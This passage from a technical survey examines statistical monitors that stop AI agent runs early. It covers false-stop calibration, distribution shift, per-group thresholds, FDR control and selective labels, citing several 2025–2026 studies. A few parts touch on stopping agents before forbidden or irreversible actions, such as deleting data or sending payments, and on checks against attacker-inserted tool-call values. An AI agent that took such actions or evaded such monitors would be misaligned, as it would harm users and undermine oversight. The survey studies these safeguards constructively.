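*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops runs by comparing them with a plan. Before the run, a language model drafts several plans for the task, and the system keeps the milestones that most of them share. It ends the run if the agent takes a forbidden or irreversible action, does poor work between milestones, or goes 16 observations without getting closer to the next one.

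In replays, DynSTEER saved 17.7% of the steps on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro. Judging the agents' work on ToolSandbox took roughly one language model call for every five agent steps, so the saving in compute was smaller and possibly zero. DynSTEER also ranked four models, and its ranking agreed with an evaluation of the complete runs on five of the six pairs of models in ToolSandbox and four of the six in SWE-bench Pro. The SWE-bench Pro result comes from only 39 tasks.

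Forbidden actions caused 58% of the stops on ToolSandbox. Checking for forbidden actions never rejects a good run if the list of them is correct, but a language model writes the list, and about 8% of its entries were not on the experts' list. On SWE-bench Pro, two thirds of the stops came from lack of progress, which an agent may still overcome.

### Comparing unfinished attempts

When an agent makes several attempts at the same task, the monitor can compare them with each other and doesn't need a threshold. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a scoring guide for the task, score all the unfinished attempts with it, and continue only the most promising. The guide might reward an agent for reproducing the bug or for checking that an edit hasn't broken anything else. The guide also draws on lessons from past tasks where attempts were ranked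 wrongly.

On SWE-bench Verified with eight attempts per task, scoring them after up to 60 steps gave these success rates:

| Agent's model | One attempt at random | Best earlier method | Unfinished attempts scored | At least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6% | 63.4% | 67.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 64.5% | 69.4% | 71.4% | 78.6% |

The method used 65% fewer tokens than the best earlier method with Nemotron, but only 7% fewer with Qwen. It still used about three times as many tokens as a single run with Nemotron, and about eight times as many with Qwen.

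The scores behind this are weak. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues used them to train a smaller model, and compared pairs of attempts at the same task where one went on to pass the tests and the other failed. The scoring guide ranked the passing attempt higher in 60.9% of pairs, close to the within-task AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65 that the study of task difficulty found after 10 to 20 turns. Such scores would be nearly useless for stopping single runs under a tight limit, but they can still help choose among eight attempts, as in best-of-N sampling.

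### Comparing the reported savings

These studies measure savings differently. EarlyEval and DynSTEER report steps, which understates the savings in tokens because an agent rereads its growing history at every step. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval saved 26% of steps but 33% of input tokens. FailFast's savings leave out the monitor's compute, which adds only an estimated 0.1% to 0.6%. StopLoss measures savings in money and includes the costs of monitoring and lost solutions.

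The methods that stop single runs can be compared by tokens or money per solved task:

| Method | False-stop target | Tasks | Reduction per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailFast | 5% | SWE-bench Verified, four models | 11–16% of tokens |
| StopLoss | 5% | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% of cost |
| Gates on internal activations | 5% | Crafting and shopping, three small models | 9–42% of tokens |

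The last row shows results for the method from Ruan and colleagues, assuming that it meets its target exactly. Its best results are much higher than those for coding, probably because the activations predicted failure from the first round of the tasks in this row. Monitors that used only the agent's behaviour did little better than guessing in the first round and needed three or four rounds to become useful.

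On coding tasks, both monitors miss most failures when they must let 95% of successful runs finish. FailFast caught 23% to 35% of failures on Verified, and StopLoss caught 5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Several differences may explain the gap. FailFast reads the task description and more of the recent history, and it learned from runs on the same benchmark. It also used nearly all of its permitted false stops, whereas StopLoss used a fifth. The monitors were also tested on different agents. GPT-5.6 Luna's median successful run on Verified took only 13 steps, so a developer who copied FailFast's ban on stopping before step 20 would leave many of Luna's runs unmonitored.

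## What can make the real false-stop rate differ from the promised one?

Every calibrated threshold so far relies on new runs resembling the calibration runs. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration runs and the new run were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new successful run's maximum score is then equally likely to have any rank among the maximums of the successful calibration runs. If a developer sets the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum of 99 successful calibration runs, a new successful run has a 5% chance of exceeding it, because it would have to rank among the top five of 100.

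The promised 5% is the average share of successful runs from the same source that the test stops, not the share of stops that are mistakes. It isn't guaranteed for a new source or for each kind of task.

### When conditions change

Suppose the old model edits code first and tests it afterwards, while its replacement starts by writing a test that fails, to reproduce the bug. The replacement's good runs now show error messages early on, and a monitor that has learned to associate error messages with failure gives them higher risk scores. If the maxima of good runs follow a normal distribution and the threshold allows 5% false stops, a rise of half a standard deviation increases the rate to 13%, and a rise of a full standard deviation increases it to 26%. (A jump from 1.0% to 27.8%, which StopLoss made between two benchmarks, would take 1.7 standard deviations.)

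Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, measured how accurate a predictor's confidence remains on a new model. The predictor followed EarlyEval's design and stopped a run once it was 95% confident of success or failure. For each of ten models, Cao trained it on the other nine models' runs on SWE-bench Verified. When the predictor stopped a run as a failure, its average confidence was 96%, but only 85% of those runs failed. When it predicted success, its confidence was much closer to the actual success rate overall, but not for GPT-5 mini. It predicted success for 235 of that model's runs with 97% confidence, and only 78% of them succeeded.

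Part of the error occurs because a new model may succeed more or less often than the models in the training data. Cao corrected for this using each model's true success rate, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. This reduced the average gap between confidence and actual outcomes from 10.6 to 4.2 percentage points for failure stops, but only from 18.6 to 14.2 for GPT-5 mini's success stops. Most pairs of new models had similar errors when they shared a predictor, so the large errors seem to be specific to a few models. A developer can't tell which models without testing each new one.

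Longer runs have more looks, which can raise the false-stop rate even if the scores at each look stay the same. If the looks are independent, going from 10 to 20 raises the rate from 5% to 9.8%. Checking after every step instead of every third step also raises the rate, but by less, because neighbouring looks share most of their evidence.

The real false-stop rate is especially likely to differ from the promised one when the score grows with length. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* also tested a rule that stops the model when its reasoning exceeds a certain length. The rule stopped the model on too many well-posed questions in collections where models reason for longer than on the calibration problems. Maxwise, which adjusts for length, avoided this.

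#### Correcting for a change

If the mix of tasks is the only thing that has changed, the developer can reweight the old runs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 successful calibration runs came from short tasks and 100 from long ones, but half of the new successful runs come from long tasks. Each short run then counts as 0.56 of a run and each long run as 5, so the result depends heavily on the 100 long runs. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to 360 under the usual formula, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

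*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested reweighting on predictions of robot movements. It measured coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the predicted range. Under a strong shift, reweighting recovered 36 percentage points of the coverage that ordinary calibration had lost. As the shift grew, the effective sample shrank and the predicted ranges widened. Similarly, a monitor's threshold would become more cautious and catch fewer failures.

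Reweighting doesn't help if long tasks themselves now produce different scores. A developer can detect such a change with a *conformal test martingale*, an e-process that tests for exchangeability. It ranks each new case among earlier ones by how unusual it is. The developer starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets on new cases being unusual. With one common betting rule, a case more unusual than 90% of the earlier ones multiplies the fortune by 1.4, and a case more unusual than only 10% of them multiplies it by 0.6. Under exchangeability, every rank is equally likely, so these bets make no profit on average. If the developer raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

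The ordinary version also raises an alarm when the change is harmless, such as a larger share of easy tasks. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reweighting the earlier cases to match the new mix before ranking. A second test checks only the inputs. If only the main test raises an alarm, the tasks probably look the same but now lead to different outcomes, as they might with a new model. If both tests raise an alarm, the tasks have probably changed too much for reweighting to work.

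On three datasets, covering medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, the weighted test took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect a harmful change with a 1% false-alarm limit. A test that tracked the error rate directly took 537 to 803. But the method needs several things:

- It needs the outcome of every case, which a monitor doesn't have for the runs it stops.
- It needs a good estimate of how the mix has changed, and errors in this estimate can themselves cause alarms.
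- New cases may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. An agent that remembers its most recent runs best would violate this.

### Averages that hide groups

As the earlier example of easy and hard tasks showed, a low overall false-stop rate can hide a high one for some users. The mix of tasks can also change. Suppose the 1,000 successful calibration runs produced these results with a single threshold:

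| Task type | Successful runs | Wrongly stopped | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Long | 100 | 32 | 32% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

If half of the successful runs later come from long tasks, the overall rate rises to 17%, even though neither group's rate has changed.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a group makes up a share p of the cases, an overall error limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p within the group. The paper studies a different error from false stops, in which a check lets through a value that an attacker has inserted into an agent's tool call. About 12% of the values specified a target, such as the account for a payment, so an overall limit of 1% could allow an error rate of about 8% for targets.

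A developer can fix this by calibrating a separate threshold for each group. It must be possible to tell which group a run belongs to while it is in progress, so the developer can define groups by type of task or repository, but not by the run's final length.

Separate thresholds require more data. As calculated earlier, a 5% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 59 successful runs. To be 95% confident that two groups both meet the limit, the developer can split the permitted 5% chance of a bad calibration sample equally between them, which raises the minimum to 72 successful runs per group. Ten groups need 104 each, or 1,040 in total. In the example, the 100 long runs are enough when there are two groups, but only if the threshold for long runs is set at the highest of the 100 maxima. It would then stop only about 1% of new successful long runs on average, and probably few failing ones.

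*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a language model answer a multiple-choice question only when it is confident enough. With one threshold for all questions, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of questions changed. Setting separate thresholds by topic and difficulty eliminated these violations for two of three models on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, but the share of questions the models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

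Very small groups have too few calibration examples to get their own guarantee. For groups with fewer than 30, Salem and colleagues use the threshold of a broader group. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of credentials in each calibration set, so they pooled them with other high-risk values. The guarantee then holds only on average across the pool, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale, and the error rate for credentials alone can still differ from the promised rate.

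### How many stops are mistakes

As the first section noted, a low false-stop rate doesn't mean that most stops are right. That also depends on the power and on how often the agent fails. Suppose a monitor has a 5% false-stop rate and 30% power, about what FailFast achieved on Qwen3.6-27B:

| Out of 1,000 runs | 66% succeed | 95% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs wrongly stopped | 5% of 660 = 33 | 5% of 950 = 47.5 |
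| Failing runs correctly stopped | 30% of 340 = 102 | 30% of 50 = 15 |
| Share of stops that are right | 102/135 = 76% | 15/62.5 = 24% |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but with the better agent it stops about three runs that would have succeeded for every one that would have failed. Wang and colleagues found that 88% of FailFast's stops were right for a model that solved 48% of its tasks, and 76% were right for one that solved 67%.

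If an agent never fails, every stop for predicted failure is a mistake. In an extreme case from Cao's data, every recorded run by Gemini 3 Pro counted as a success, so all 25 of the predictor's failure stops were wrong, at an average confidence of 96%. The labels may be faulty, since a perfect record on SWE-bench Verified is implausible for that model, and Cao excluded the model from the main tests.

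If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, the false-stop rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for three quarters of the stops to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes 598 successful runs. These figures are optimistic because they are based on catching 30% of the failures, and a stricter threshold would catch fewer.

### Several monitors on one run

The false-stop rate can rise when a developer uses several monitors, such as one for loops, another for dangerous commands and a third for general signs of failure. Suppose each has a 5% false-stop rate and any of them can end the run. The combined rate is 5% if they always stop the same good runs, 14.3% if they are independent, and 15% if they never stop the same good run. The simplest remedy is to replay all the monitors together on the calibration runs and count a run as wrongly stopped if any of them stops it.

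E-processes allow several ways to combine the evidence. Suppose three monitors have evidence of 50, 9 and 4 against "this run will succeed", and the total limit is 5%.

- Giving each monitor a third of the limit raises its threshold from 20 to 60, so the run continues.
- Averaging gives 21, which is above 20, so the run stops. This is valid even if the monitors depend on one another, provided each remains an e-process when someone can see all three.
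- Multiplying gives 1,800, but this generally requires each monitor to contribute independent evidence. Two monitors that read the same error message could each reach 5, and their product of 25 would count the message twice.

*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) studies separate hypotheses, such as whether a drug works in each of ten diseases. Averaging the evidence across diseases is fastest when the drug works in only one, and multiplying it is fastest when the drug works in all ten. Their method mixes the products for every possible combination of diseases, so nobody has to know in advance how many the drug works in. But it assumes that the data streams are independent, and monitors that read the same run are unlikely to be.

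### Retries

A retry can repair a false stop only if the cause was specific to the first attempt. If false stops happen independently in 5% of good attempts, two in a row happen in only 0.25% of cases. But if they happen because 5% of tasks have a noisy terminal that always triggers the monitor, the monitor stops the retry too, and the user pays for two attempts without getting a result.

Retries also weaken exchangeability. They happen mainly on tasks where the monitor has already raised an alarm, and these tasks are probably harder than average. The agent may also start with edits from the previous attempt. Calibrating only on first attempts misses both differences, so the developer should include retries in the calibration runs and count false stops on retries separately.

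Even deciding whether to retry takes a lot of data. Jain and Vedam examined 130 recorded runs on 19 SymPy issues. For one model, restarting after 16 calls appeared to raise the success rate by 2.3 percentage points, but the whole gain came from a single failed attempt. They made 103 comparisons between restarting and continuing, across six possible restart times, and none had enough data to show which was better under their strict test.

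### Thousands of runs at once

A company that monitors thousands of runs may want to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of its stops that are mistakes. The e-BH method can do this using e-values. An e-value is the evidence in an e-process at the moment someone stops to read it. With G runs and a limit of α, e-BH sorts the runs by e-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least G/(kα), and stops the top k runs.

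For ten runs and a limit of 20%, stopping one run requires evidence of at least 50, stopping two requires at least 25 for each, stopping three requires 16.7, and stopping four requires 12.5, with the threshold continuing to fall as more runs are stopped. If the four highest values are 60, 30, 18 and 9, the method stops three runs. With 1,000 runs and a limit of 10%, stopping a single run requires evidence of 10,000, and stopping 50 requires at least 200 for each. The method avoids the base-rate problem by requiring much stronger evidence, which short runs may never produce.

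The limit holds no matter how the runs depend on one another, as long as the developer decides in advance when to do the analysis. But Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, show that the limit can fail if someone watches all the runs and chooses when to stop.

Their counterexample uses two sequences of fair coin tosses. A gambler bets half of the current fortune on heads at every toss of the first coin, so heads multiplies it by 1.5 and tails by 0.5. The second sequence reveals the first coin's tosses one round early. Someone who sees both can stop after the first toss if the next one will be tails, and otherwise stay for one more:

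| First two tosses | Stops after | Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 2.25 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 1.50 |
| Tails, heads | 2 | 0.75 |
| Tails, tails | 1 | 0.50 |

The average is 1.25, but an e-process must average no more than 1 when someone stops. The first sequence is a valid e-process for anyone who watches only that sequence, but not for someone who also sees the second.

Agents that share a codebase could leak information in the same way. If agent B runs the shared tests just before agent A does, B's result shows what result A will get. A monitor watching both agents could then wait for A's next step only when that step will add evidence of failure.

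The limit on each run's own false-stop rate still holds, because the chance that its evidence ever reaches 1/α doesn't depend on who is watching. But the false discovery rate across G runs could in the worst case grow by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/G, roughly the logarithm of G. For 1,000 runs the factor is 7.5, so a 5% limit could become 37%.

The method remains valid at any stopping time if the runs are independent, or if each round's new results depend on the past only through information visible at the start of that round. The three statisticians expect the second condition to hold in most reasonable applications. If a developer can't be sure that either condition holds, one remedy is to replace each run's evidence with 1 less than the square root of its highest value so far, so a peak of 441 counts as only 20.

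### Outcomes nobody sees

Replaying recorded runs can measure false stops before launch because those runs continued to the end. In live use, a rising false-stop rate produces more stops and fewer completed successes, but so does a batch of harder tasks.

The general name for this problem is *selective labels*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases the defendant. Using only the observed cases can be badly misleading. Suppose a developer recalibrates a monitor every month on the successful runs that finished the month before, setting the threshold to stop 5% of them. Each new sample lacks the high-scoring runs that the monitor stopped, so the threshold keeps falling. With the twelfth threshold, the monitor stops 46% of the runs that would have succeeded.

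A system can estimate the false-stop rate by letting a random share of flagged runs finish. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 runs, and each flagged run has a 20% chance of being allowed to continue. About 200 finish, and 60 of them succeed. Each of these represents five flagged runs, so about 300 of the flagged runs would have succeeded. If 5,700 unflagged runs also succeeded, the monitor flagged about 300 of the 6,000 runs that would succeed if left to finish, so the false-stop rate of its alarms is about 5%.

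*PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system for checking content quality, uses the same weighting to estimate how many bad items pass its automatic filter. The audit probabilities can differ between items, as long as the system records them.

The runs allowed to continue past a stop signal have to be chosen at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers if, given the recorded information, whether someone sees an outcome does not depend on what the outcome is, and every kind of case has some chance of being seen. Random continuation meets both conditions. If an engineer instead lets only the promising runs finish, both conditions fail and the engineer would overestimate the false-stop rate.

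#### How many runs it takes

If all flagged runs finish, 200 successful runs estimate a true rate of 5% with a standard error of:

> √(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points

The estimate will usually fall between 2% and 8%, so 200 runs are enough to detect a jump to 28% but not to distinguish 5% from 7%. Narrowing the margin to ±1 percentage point takes about 1,800 successful runs.

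If the developer lets only 20% of flagged runs finish, the standard error with 200 successful runs grows to about 3.4 points, because the developer sees the outcome of only about two of the ten wrongly flagged runs. Getting back to the original precision then takes almost 1,000 successful runs. A practical compromise is to let every flagged run finish for the first few weeks after a model change, and a small random share after that.

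#### When a flagged run must not finish

If the monitor's only purpose is to save compute, finishing a flagged run costs no more than having no monitor. *ESPO* (2026) describes a method that cuts off unpromising reasoning while a model is in training, where a complete run harms nobody. Comparison with full runs gave a false-stop rate of 2.7%. (The paper describes this figure both as a share of all runs and as a share of potentially correct ones. If half of all runs would be correct, 2.7% of all runs would be 5.4% of the correct ones.)

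Other runs can do irreversible damage. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) stops robots early to protect the machine and its surroundings, so letting a random share of flagged robots continue would defeat the purpose. The same goes for an agent that is about to delete customer data or send a payment. The developer can sometimes finish such a run in an isolated copy of the system with a simulated payment service. Harmful text is easier to handle because the model can finish the answer without showing it to the user, though storing the result may carry risks.

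Where none of this is possible, appeals still provide some evidence. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) shows that the number of content-moderation decisions reversed on appeal is a lower bound on the number of wrongful ones, provided each reversal concerns a different decision and applies the original standard to the original evidence. Suppose 375 monitored runs succeeded, and reviewers conclude that another 25 would have succeeded if the monitor hadn't stopped them. If the reviewers are right, the false-stop rate is at least 25/400, or 6.3%, so a 5% limit has failed. Few reversals wouldn't show that the limit held, because many users may have started again without appealing.
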